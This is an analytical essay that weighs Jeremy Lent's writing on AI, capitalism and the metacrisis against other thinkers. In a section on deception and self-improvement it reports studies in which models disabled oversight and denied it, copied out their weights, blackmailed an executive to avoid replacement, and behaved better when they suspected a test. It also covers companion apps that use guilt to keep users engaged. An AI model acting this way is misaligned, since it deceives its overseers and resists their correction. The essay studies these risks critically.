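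A more serious problem is that Lent's two descriptions of machine intelligence conflict. He calls it "purely analytical" and also "nothing other than a pattern recognition device". He supports his division of intelligence by citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking. Lent matches intuition with animate intelligence, but Kahneman explains skilled intuition largely as pattern recognition. A chess master sees a good move at a glance because the position resembles thousands of earlier ones, then uses analysis to check where the move leads. If AI is a pattern recognition device, Lent's own scheme should class it as intuitive.

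The history of AI also counts against the description "purely analytical". Early programs followed explicit logical rules and were very bad at recognizing faces. Neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, became good at this well before they could manage long chains of reasoning. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used both methods. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure examined what would follow.

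Lent could drop the word "analytical" and keep most of what he means. A chess master has a body that gets tired and nervous, while a model doesn't get hungry and, as far as anyone knows, feels no pain. Lent also relies on the linguist George Lakoff, who argues that abstract ideas grow out of bodily experience, as when people speak of high prices or close friends. A model learns these metaphors only second hand, from text written by people with bodies. The defensible version of Lent's claim is that AI lacks life and feeling, which may well be true but doesn't establish how dangerous AI is.

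### Does a dangerous system have to be alive?

Lent also denies that human intelligence is substrate-independent. He thinks a person's pattern of thought could not run on a different material, while an AI can, since anyone can copy its program to a new computer.

Functionalist philosophers disagree because they define a mental state by its causes and effects. If surgeons replaced one of your neurons with a chip that responded to every signal exactly as the neuron did, the rest of your brain would carry on as before. If they repeated this until no neurons were left, you would behave the same way throughout, and it would be hard to name the point at which your intelligence disappeared. Lent's best answer is that no chip could replace a neuron, because neurons also respond to hormones and the state of the body. A functionalist would reply that the hormones and the body could be copied too. Copying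 them might never be practical, but Lent's claim is about what is possible in principle.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a similar disagreement among AI researchers. Realists think intelligence is one capacity that researchers can compare across all systems, while pluralists think there are many kinds, which depend on particular bodies and surroundings. An octopus, for example, does much of its processing in its arms, and pluralists doubt that its intelligence can be separated from its body.

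One realist definition, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores an agent like this:

intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of (weight of the environment × the agent's performance there)

If there were only two environments, weighted equally, an agent that scored 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other would have an intelligence of 0.6, whether it was a crow or a computer. Pluralists object that there is no neutral way to choose the weights. Even so, the formula roughly captures what makes a misaligned system dangerous, which is its ability to achieve its goals in many different situations, whether or not it feels anything.

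Oldenburg and colleagues say that realists worry most about superintelligence, while pluralists worry about present harms in particular settings, such as biased software in criminal courts. In 2023 Lent held a pluralist theory of intelligence but feared superintelligence, as realists do. The two are consistent, because a machine could surpass people at conceptual intelligence alone and still kill them. But on that reasoning, his case for the danger doesn't depend on animate intelligence.

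Minai also starts from living things but reaches a more worrying conclusion. To cope with an unpredictable world, an agent needs autonomy, creativity and drives of its own, above all self-preservation, and these would also let it deceive and disobey. If that is right, AI would become more dangerous as it came to resemble animate intelligence.

Minai exaggerates how many such attributes a useful machine needs. The paper lists thirteen and holds that a robot waiter without all of them would be worse than useless, yet restaurants already use simple robots to carry dishes. A separate drive for self-preservation may be unnecessary too. A system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it could not pursue the goal afterward. It need not feel fear to do this, just as the corporation, which Lent treats as a misaligned AI, has no feelings.

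Lent's theory is more useful as advice to people. He hopes that people who recognize their own animate intelligence will feel connected to other life and choose better goals. That could change what they ask AI to do, but it would not help engineers make AI comply.

### Attachment hacking

In the July 2026 essay that Resilience republished in October, Lent gives far more space to companionship than to extinction. He takes the term "attachment hacking" from the philosopher Zak Stein, who uses it for AI products that exploit the human need to bond. People form attachments from infancy, starting with their parents, and these early bonds are the basis for later emotional health. An assistant optimized for engagement can seem to understand and care at any hour. Users may come to confide in it and neglect their friends, which makes the assistant harder to give up.

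Lent writes that some users have lost their grip on reality, and that this has led to divorces, lost jobs and suicides. Stein and others worry more about a milder harm to many more people, who ask a chatbot for the advice or approval that they once sought from family and friends. Lent attributes the attraction partly to the human habit of seeing minds where there are none, for which he cites Scott Atran's *Faces in the Clouds*. (Stewart Guthrie wrote that book.)

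Max-Neef's concept of a pseudo-satisfier, something that gives a false sense of meeting a need, would have helped here, though Lent does not use the term. One practical test based on it is whether a lonely person has more or less affection in their life after a year with a chatbot.

Lent cites the Center for Humane Technology for the claim that therapy and companionship have become the most popular use of AI. The claim seems to come from Marc Zao-Sanders's *How People Are Really Using Gen AI in 2025*, an article in *Harvard Business Review*. Zao-Sanders gathered examples from online forums such as Reddit and ranked 100 uses by their apparent usefulness and reach, with therapy and companionship first. But people are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that tidied up an email, so this method can't show which use is most common.

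*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, used software to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations held on consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. Practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80%.

Lent's claim is therefore wrong about ChatGPT by a wide margin. Still, users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and 1.9% of that is more than 300 million. The study left out companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, where the share is surely much higher.

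Evidence of harm is harder to get. In a 2025 experiment, Cathy Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but let people decide how much to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

There is better evidence that companies exploit attachment. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells to companion apps in 2025. In more than a third of them, the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to fourteen times. One wellness app in the sample did none of this, so companies can choose to avoid it. Attachment hacking is partly an old way of selling attention, but Lent is right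 to treat it as a new danger because AI, unlike television, can respond to what people confide.

### Deception and self-improvement

Lent devotes one sentence of the 2026 essay to misaligned models. He writes that in carefully designed tests, leading models have lied to their operators, tried to copy themselves to other servers to avoid shutdown, and tried to blackmail fictional executives. Just before this, he describes a fraud in which criminals used deepfakes of an executive's colleagues on a video call to obtain $25 million. The fraud is the opposite problem, because the software did what the criminals wanted.

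*Will AI Be Alive?*, in The New Atlantis, describes OpenAI's finding that in tests its o1 model sometimes tried to disable its oversight, denied having done so, and tried to copy out its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. In a separate experiment, models from Meta and Alibaba made working copies of themselves, but the researchers had told them to.

The blackmail result depends heavily on the set-up. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models from several companies access to an invented firm's email. Each model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so this figure doesn't show how often it would do this in ordinary use. In another version, they asked the model to consider whether the situation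 was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% where it concluded that it was being tested. This is a problem for safety testing, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes cases in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Such recklessness can do harm even without a drive for self-preservation.

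In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tentatively agreed with Anthropic's broader claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Safety that depends on limited capabilities will not last if those capabilities keep growing, so Lent's demand for restrictions has more support now than when he made it in 2023.

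He thinks capability is growing exponentially because AI-generated code allows "recursive self-improvement", in which models help to build better models. Anthropic has told investors that its models write much of its code, which supports part of this claim. But the overall speedup depends on the rest of the work too. If coding is half the work of developing a model and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 55% as long, so progress is only about 1.8 times as fast. The explosion Good described would require AI to speed up almost every step, including experiments that have to wait for scarce computing power.

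### How Lent's view changed

In 2017 Lent thought that people who warned about runaway AI were worried about the wrong thing, because corporations were already doing what these people feared AI would do. By 2023 he regarded AI itself as an existential risk. In the July 2026 essay he describes AI mainly as accelerating existing harms, with attachment hacking and deceptive models as additional dangers. He no longer mentions extinction or superintelligence.

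This is a change of emphasis more than of theory, since Lent had already called AI an accelerant in 2023, crediting the idea to the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger. He uses nearly the same sentence in both essays, about AI's stunning power transforming virtually every domain of life with effects that nobody can predict. In 2023 he followed it with Good's intelligence explosion and the end of humanity. In 2026 it comes after his description of a *Star Trek* episode in which an addictive game takes over a starship's crew.

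He gives no reason for the change. More reassuring evidence can't explain it, because researchers documented far more misaligned behavior after 2023 than before. He may return to the subject, since he announced the July essay as the first of three. The other two are to cover the opportunities AI offers people who want to transform society and what it would mean to develop AI "truly aligned with human and more-than-human flourishing".

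The emphasis affects what should happen first. If AI mainly accelerates extraction, reforming the economy would remove most of the danger. But a worker-owned cooperative could also build a misaligned superintelligence, even if it felt less pressure to hurry, so restrictions on AI could not wait for the economic reforms to finish.

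## How Lent's view compares with those of other metacrisis thinkers

Other writers on the metacrisis or civilizational collapse mostly agree with Lent that AI makes existing crises worse. They disagree with him and with each other about why companies and governments keep building AI, and so about what would make it safe.

### Schmachtenberger and multipolar traps

Daniel Schmachtenberger, whom Lent credits with the idea of AI as an accelerant, argues that a few underlying dynamics generate many different catastrophic risks. Solving the risks one at a time therefore tends to move the harm somewhere else. NonZeroSumJames, in *WHAT IS THE META-CRISIS?*, repeats his example of elephant poaching: if rangers stamp it out in one region, the poachers may turn to a more endangered species. Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, discuss how AI adds risks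 of its own and also speeds up the whole process. In a later conversation, published by The Great Simplification (2024), Schmachtenberger said that anyone whose technology might cause irreversible catastrophe should have to prove it safe first. He gave the example of leaded gasoline, which he said cost Americans a billion IQ points before the law caught up. (A 2022 study by Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated 824 million.)

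The most important dynamic for AI is the multipolar trap, in which each competitor acts rationally but all end up worse off. Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to spend six months on safety tests. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for company A.

| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3 | 1 |
| A skips the tests | 4 | 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains by skipping the tests. The same is true for B, so both skip them and get 2, although each would get 3 if both tested. A regulator can prevent this with a fine of more than 1 for skipping. But if AI raises the value of getting ahead from 4 to 10, the fine has to exceed 7, and if inspectors catch only half the offenders, it has to exceed 14.

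### Hagens and physical limits

Nate Hagens, who hosts the podcast The Great Simplification, describes the world economy as a "superorganism" in which billions of people pursuing their own ends together behave like one energy-hungry creature. In February 2026 he responded to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had compared powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data center. Hagens takes Amodei's list of dangers seriously but complains that the essay barely covers energy, water, materials or ecological limits. He also calls institutions "the real alignment layer", arguing that most harm in the modern world comes from bad incentives and captured regulators, which a well-aligned model would not fix.

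Hagens mainly challenges the future Amodei hopes for, in which the economy grows by 10 to 20% a year. Hagens says it would double every five to ten years, but at those rates it would double every four to seven. After a decade of 10% growth, output would be 2.6 times as large. If material use per dollar of output kept falling by only half a percent a year, as it has since 1970, the world would then need about 2.5 times today's materials. That is a strong case against such growth lasting long, unless AI cuts material use far faster than any earlier technology did.

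Hagens is less convincing on energy as a limit to AI itself. The International Energy Agency projects that data centers will use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. Local grids can delay construction, but that does not amount to a global limit.

### Bendell and the choice of tools

Jem Bendell, a writer on sustainability, has predicted societal collapse from climate change since 2018. He left AI out of his book on the subject because he wanted to rely on data about what was already happening. In *After the Alarm* (November 2025), he says that reports of AI causing human extinction "woke me up a bit". He now divides AI safety into five areas: environmental, consumer, societal, existential and governance. Governance covers AI companies' efforts to escape legal liability for the harm their products do. He suspects that talk of conscious AI might help them escape it, because a product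 that seems to make its own choices draws blame away from its maker.

Bendell expects collapse, but he is relaxed about many of the harms that alarm Lent. He thinks workers who lose their jobs to AI might use it to outcompete their former employers, and he used it to choose a surgeon for his kitten's knee. He rejects technological determinism, the belief that people cannot steer how a technology spreads.

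Bendell advises organisations to avoid the big American companies where possible and run DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on servers they control. He cites an analysis that DeepSeek needs 2% to 10% of the energy its American rivals use. That figure is doubtful as a general rule. In a small test that *MIT Technology Review* reported in January 2025, a DeepSeek model used 87% more energy than a Meta model of the same size because it wrote much longer answers. The advice also conflicts with his worry about extinction. Downloadable models weaken a few companies' control over AI, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after thousands of people have copied it.

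### Landry and Rice's theorem

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, is the most pessimistic of the four. He argues that nobody can ever assure the long-term alignment of advanced AI, and he bases this partly on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it concerns what a program does rather than how it is written. Rice proved that no single method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

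If you had a perfect safety checker, you could take any program *P* and write a new program that runs *P* in isolation and does something unsafe if *P* finishes. The new program is unsafe exactly when *P* finishes, so you could use the checker to determine whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program, so a perfect safety checker cannot exist.

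Landry draws a much larger conclusion in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, from 2023. To assure alignment, he says, people would have to know an AI's inputs, model its workings, predict its outputs, judge whether those outputs are aligned, and block the bad ones. He thinks people can't do any of these well enough. In the general case, he says, they cannot establish that a system will be even 10% aligned over ten minutes.

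Rice's theorem concerns all possible programs, but engineers need a proof only about the one they are building. They can see that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless without a checker that works on every program. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code, did what its specification required. Engineers can also refuse to use any program they cannot prove safe.

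The ten-minute claim fails for another reason. A computer can carry out only a finite number of steps in ten minutes, so in principle someone could check every step a sealed machine would take, for every input it could read in that time, though in practice there would be far too many inputs. Landry's position is stronger if he means that nobody has such a proof for a large neural network, or even a precise specification of human welfare to prove it against. Both points are true, but neither follows from Rice's theorem, and either could change.

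Jim Rutt, the show's host, objected that engineers can't guarantee a bridge either. They reduce the risk until it is acceptable, and AI developers could do the same by testing a model on a million questions. If it passed them all, and the questions were a random sample of real use, the developers could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about three in a million.

Landry's best answer, which does not depend on Rice's theorem, is that tests gradually stop resembling real use because people publish a model's output on the web, where it becomes training data for the next model. He also expects technology to evolve over centuries toward whatever sustains machines, at the expense of living things, and calls this "substrate needs convergence". The feedback through training data is real, but his long-term forecast is much more speculative because it requires people to lose control and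 never regain it.

### Is the root cause capital or competition?

In the July 2026 essay, which Resilience republished, Lent calls global capitalism the "overwhelmingly dominant force" behind AI's development. But near the end he writes that "economic and geopolitical pressures" are driving a worldwide race to deploy AI before anyone has tested it enough. He does not explain how geopolitical pressures fit with Windigo's Law, which concerns only capital.

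States without capitalist investors have also run such races and been caught in multipolar traps. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly because its officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

In the AI race, the two motives are hard to separate. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how Elon Musk promised "patriotic" support to the US military and quickly struck a deal for it to use Grok, his company's model, on classified systems. His motive could have been patriotism, business or both. In the military's dispute with Anthropic, though, the government was the one demanding fewer limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, also puts rivalry between states at the center of his forecast *AI 2027*. In his 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described how a race between the United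 States and China could hasten a takeover by misaligned AI.

Hagens suggests that governments are also motivated by a need for AI-driven growth to manage their debts, though he admits this is partly speculation. Suppose a government owes 100% of a year's national output at 4% interest and otherwise balances its budget. A year later, its debt is about 102% of output if output has grown by 2%, but about 98% if output has grown by 6%. Lent could count this as evidence for his view, since the bondholders are capital. But a government would want the growth even if it owed the money to its own citizens.

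Good evidence also supports Lent's view. Private investors have paid for most of the leading models, and the profit motive explains a lot about how companies use them. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, imagine an AI assistant that saves a doctor time. The technology does not determine whether the doctor spends that time with patients or the managers give the doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. Schneier and Sanders also point to China, where developers in a different political system give away smaller and cheaper models. That comparison does not separate the effects of the two systems as clearly as they suggest, because Alibaba, one of the main Chinese developers, has shareholders, and American limits on chip exports give all the Chinese developers a reason to economize.

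Lent's emphasis on capital better explains what companies build, while Schmachtenberger's emphasis on competition better explains why nobody stops. A defence ministry, for example, has little reason to design a companion app that makes lonely people feel guilty for saying goodbye. Schmachtenberger's account is also broader, since it covers companies chasing returns as one kind of competitor, while Lent's doesn't obviously account for the Soviet laboratories. But some competition is harmless, such as that between bakeries, so a theory of competition still has to explain which contests are dangerous. In the case of AI, much of that explanation will concern money.

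Bendell is closest to Lent here, because he worries most about corporate power. Hagens treats markets and governments as parts of the same superorganism. Landry is furthest from Lent. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that he thinks of businesses as components of the AI system, rather than of AI as a component of businesses. On that view, changing who owns the businesses would not stop the main process.

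### Would a publicly owned laboratory be safe?

If a publicly owned laboratory that had no shareholders and sold nothing set out to build a superintelligence, several of the dangers Lent describes would be smaller. With no advertising business, the laboratory would have no reason to keep people using a chatbot compulsively, and the public could share whatever wealth its machines produced.

Public AI already exists on a smaller scale. Schneier and Sanders praise Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built on existing public computers powered by hydropower. Its developers used public web pages and left out sites that had opted out, which is a weaker standard than using only data licensed for AI, as Schneier and Sanders say they did. Apertus shows that a public body can choose different data and goals. It is much less capable than the leading commercial models, so it offers no evidence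 about a public superintelligence.

The danger of misalignment would remain. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's long-standing warnings about extinction. It argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and that today's methods will very likely give it the wrong ones, so the expected result is human extinction. You can doubt any of these steps, but none depends on who owns the laboratory.

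Public ownership does not prevent accidents either. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

A public laboratory could still reduce the risk if it replaced several competing ones. If each attempt to build a superintelligence had a 5% chance of disaster, five rivals making one attempt each would run a combined risk of about 23%, assuming their failures were independent. A single laboratory making one attempt would run a 5% risk, and it could take its time. But this benefit depends on having no rivals, so two public laboratories in hostile countries would face the same choice as the two companies that skipped their tests.

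Lent's 2023 proposal to restrict AI until researchers solve alignment would also cover a public laboratory. In the 2026 essay he does not say whether AI would be safe under a different economic system. Schmachtenberger's burden of proof would apply to any owner, and Landry would expect the laboratory to fail in the long run however well people ran it.

Hagens gives two answers in the same talk. He quotes the systems scientist Dennis Meadows, who told him that new tools only amplify the priorities of whoever holds them. This implies that a society with better priorities would get better results. Hagens later says that developers grow AI systems rather than build them, so the systems may have "strange drives" that nobody intended. Both points may be right, but if AI systems do have such drives, a better economy would not be enough to ensure good results.

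### Can fear of AI lead to reform?

In the 2023 essay published by Resilience, Lent hoped that AI might unite humanity, as people sometimes imagine a hostile alien species would. He argued that climate change and similar problems unfold too slowly to feel like emergencies to brains that evolved on the savannah, but that AI might be frightening enough to alert people to the wider crisis. In July 2026 he returned to the idea and announced that his next article would explore how AI's dangers might become "the catalysts of a turn toward a society based on fairness, justice, and dignity".

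The hope depends on the danger being visible. If Landry is right that the worst harm builds up over centuries, AI is another slow problem of the kind people ignore.

Many people did become alarmed in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, Solnit (2026) called it the week someone pulled the fire alarm on AI. Siegler (2026) wrote in *AI's "No Fate" Future* that fear of extinction had spread well beyond fringe forums and Bay Area dinners, and that Siegler's own family kept sending messages about it.

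Some of this alarm reached the environmental movement, as Lent had hoped. In *A human environmentalism*, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben (2026) listed pollution from data centers, lost jobs and the possible deaths of billions as good reasons to "pull the plug". But he also called the piece a digression and promised to return soon to climate and energy.

Others did not unite around the threat. Solnit reports that some people thought Coxon's warning was a publicity stunt, because they distrust everyone in the industry. Bregman's *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* accuses liberals and the left of denying the danger of AI, just as the right denied climate change. In February, Hagens had predicted that AI would soon become a matter of political identity, as climate did.

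Governments responded actively but adopted few binding rules. On September 14, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, but in November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

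Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that neither the United States nor China signed. Later that month, the UN's secretary-general asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international compact to keep AI under human control.

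The most concrete proposal came from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. A company caught in a multipolar trap has good reason to ask for such laws, because if they also bind its rivals, it can slow down without falling behind. The proposal would not change the companies' ownership or their pursuit of growth.

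AI is so hard to restrain because many people want it, which Lent's comparison with aliens leaves out. Unlike an alien invasion, AI attracts investors, and people worry that China might get it first. Fear of AI can even speed up the race if each government concludes that letting its rival build a superintelligence would be worse than building one itself.

Three months is too short to rule out a larger response. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, they took about ten months to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kokotajlo is working toward a similar kind of agreement. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) discuss his "Plan A", a proposal rather than a prediction, and how the United States and China might agree to slow AI development. The test ban is a good precedent for Kokotajlo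 because it shows that fear can bring rivals to a limited agreement. But both countries kept their economic systems and went on testing bombs underground, so it is a poor precedent for Lent.
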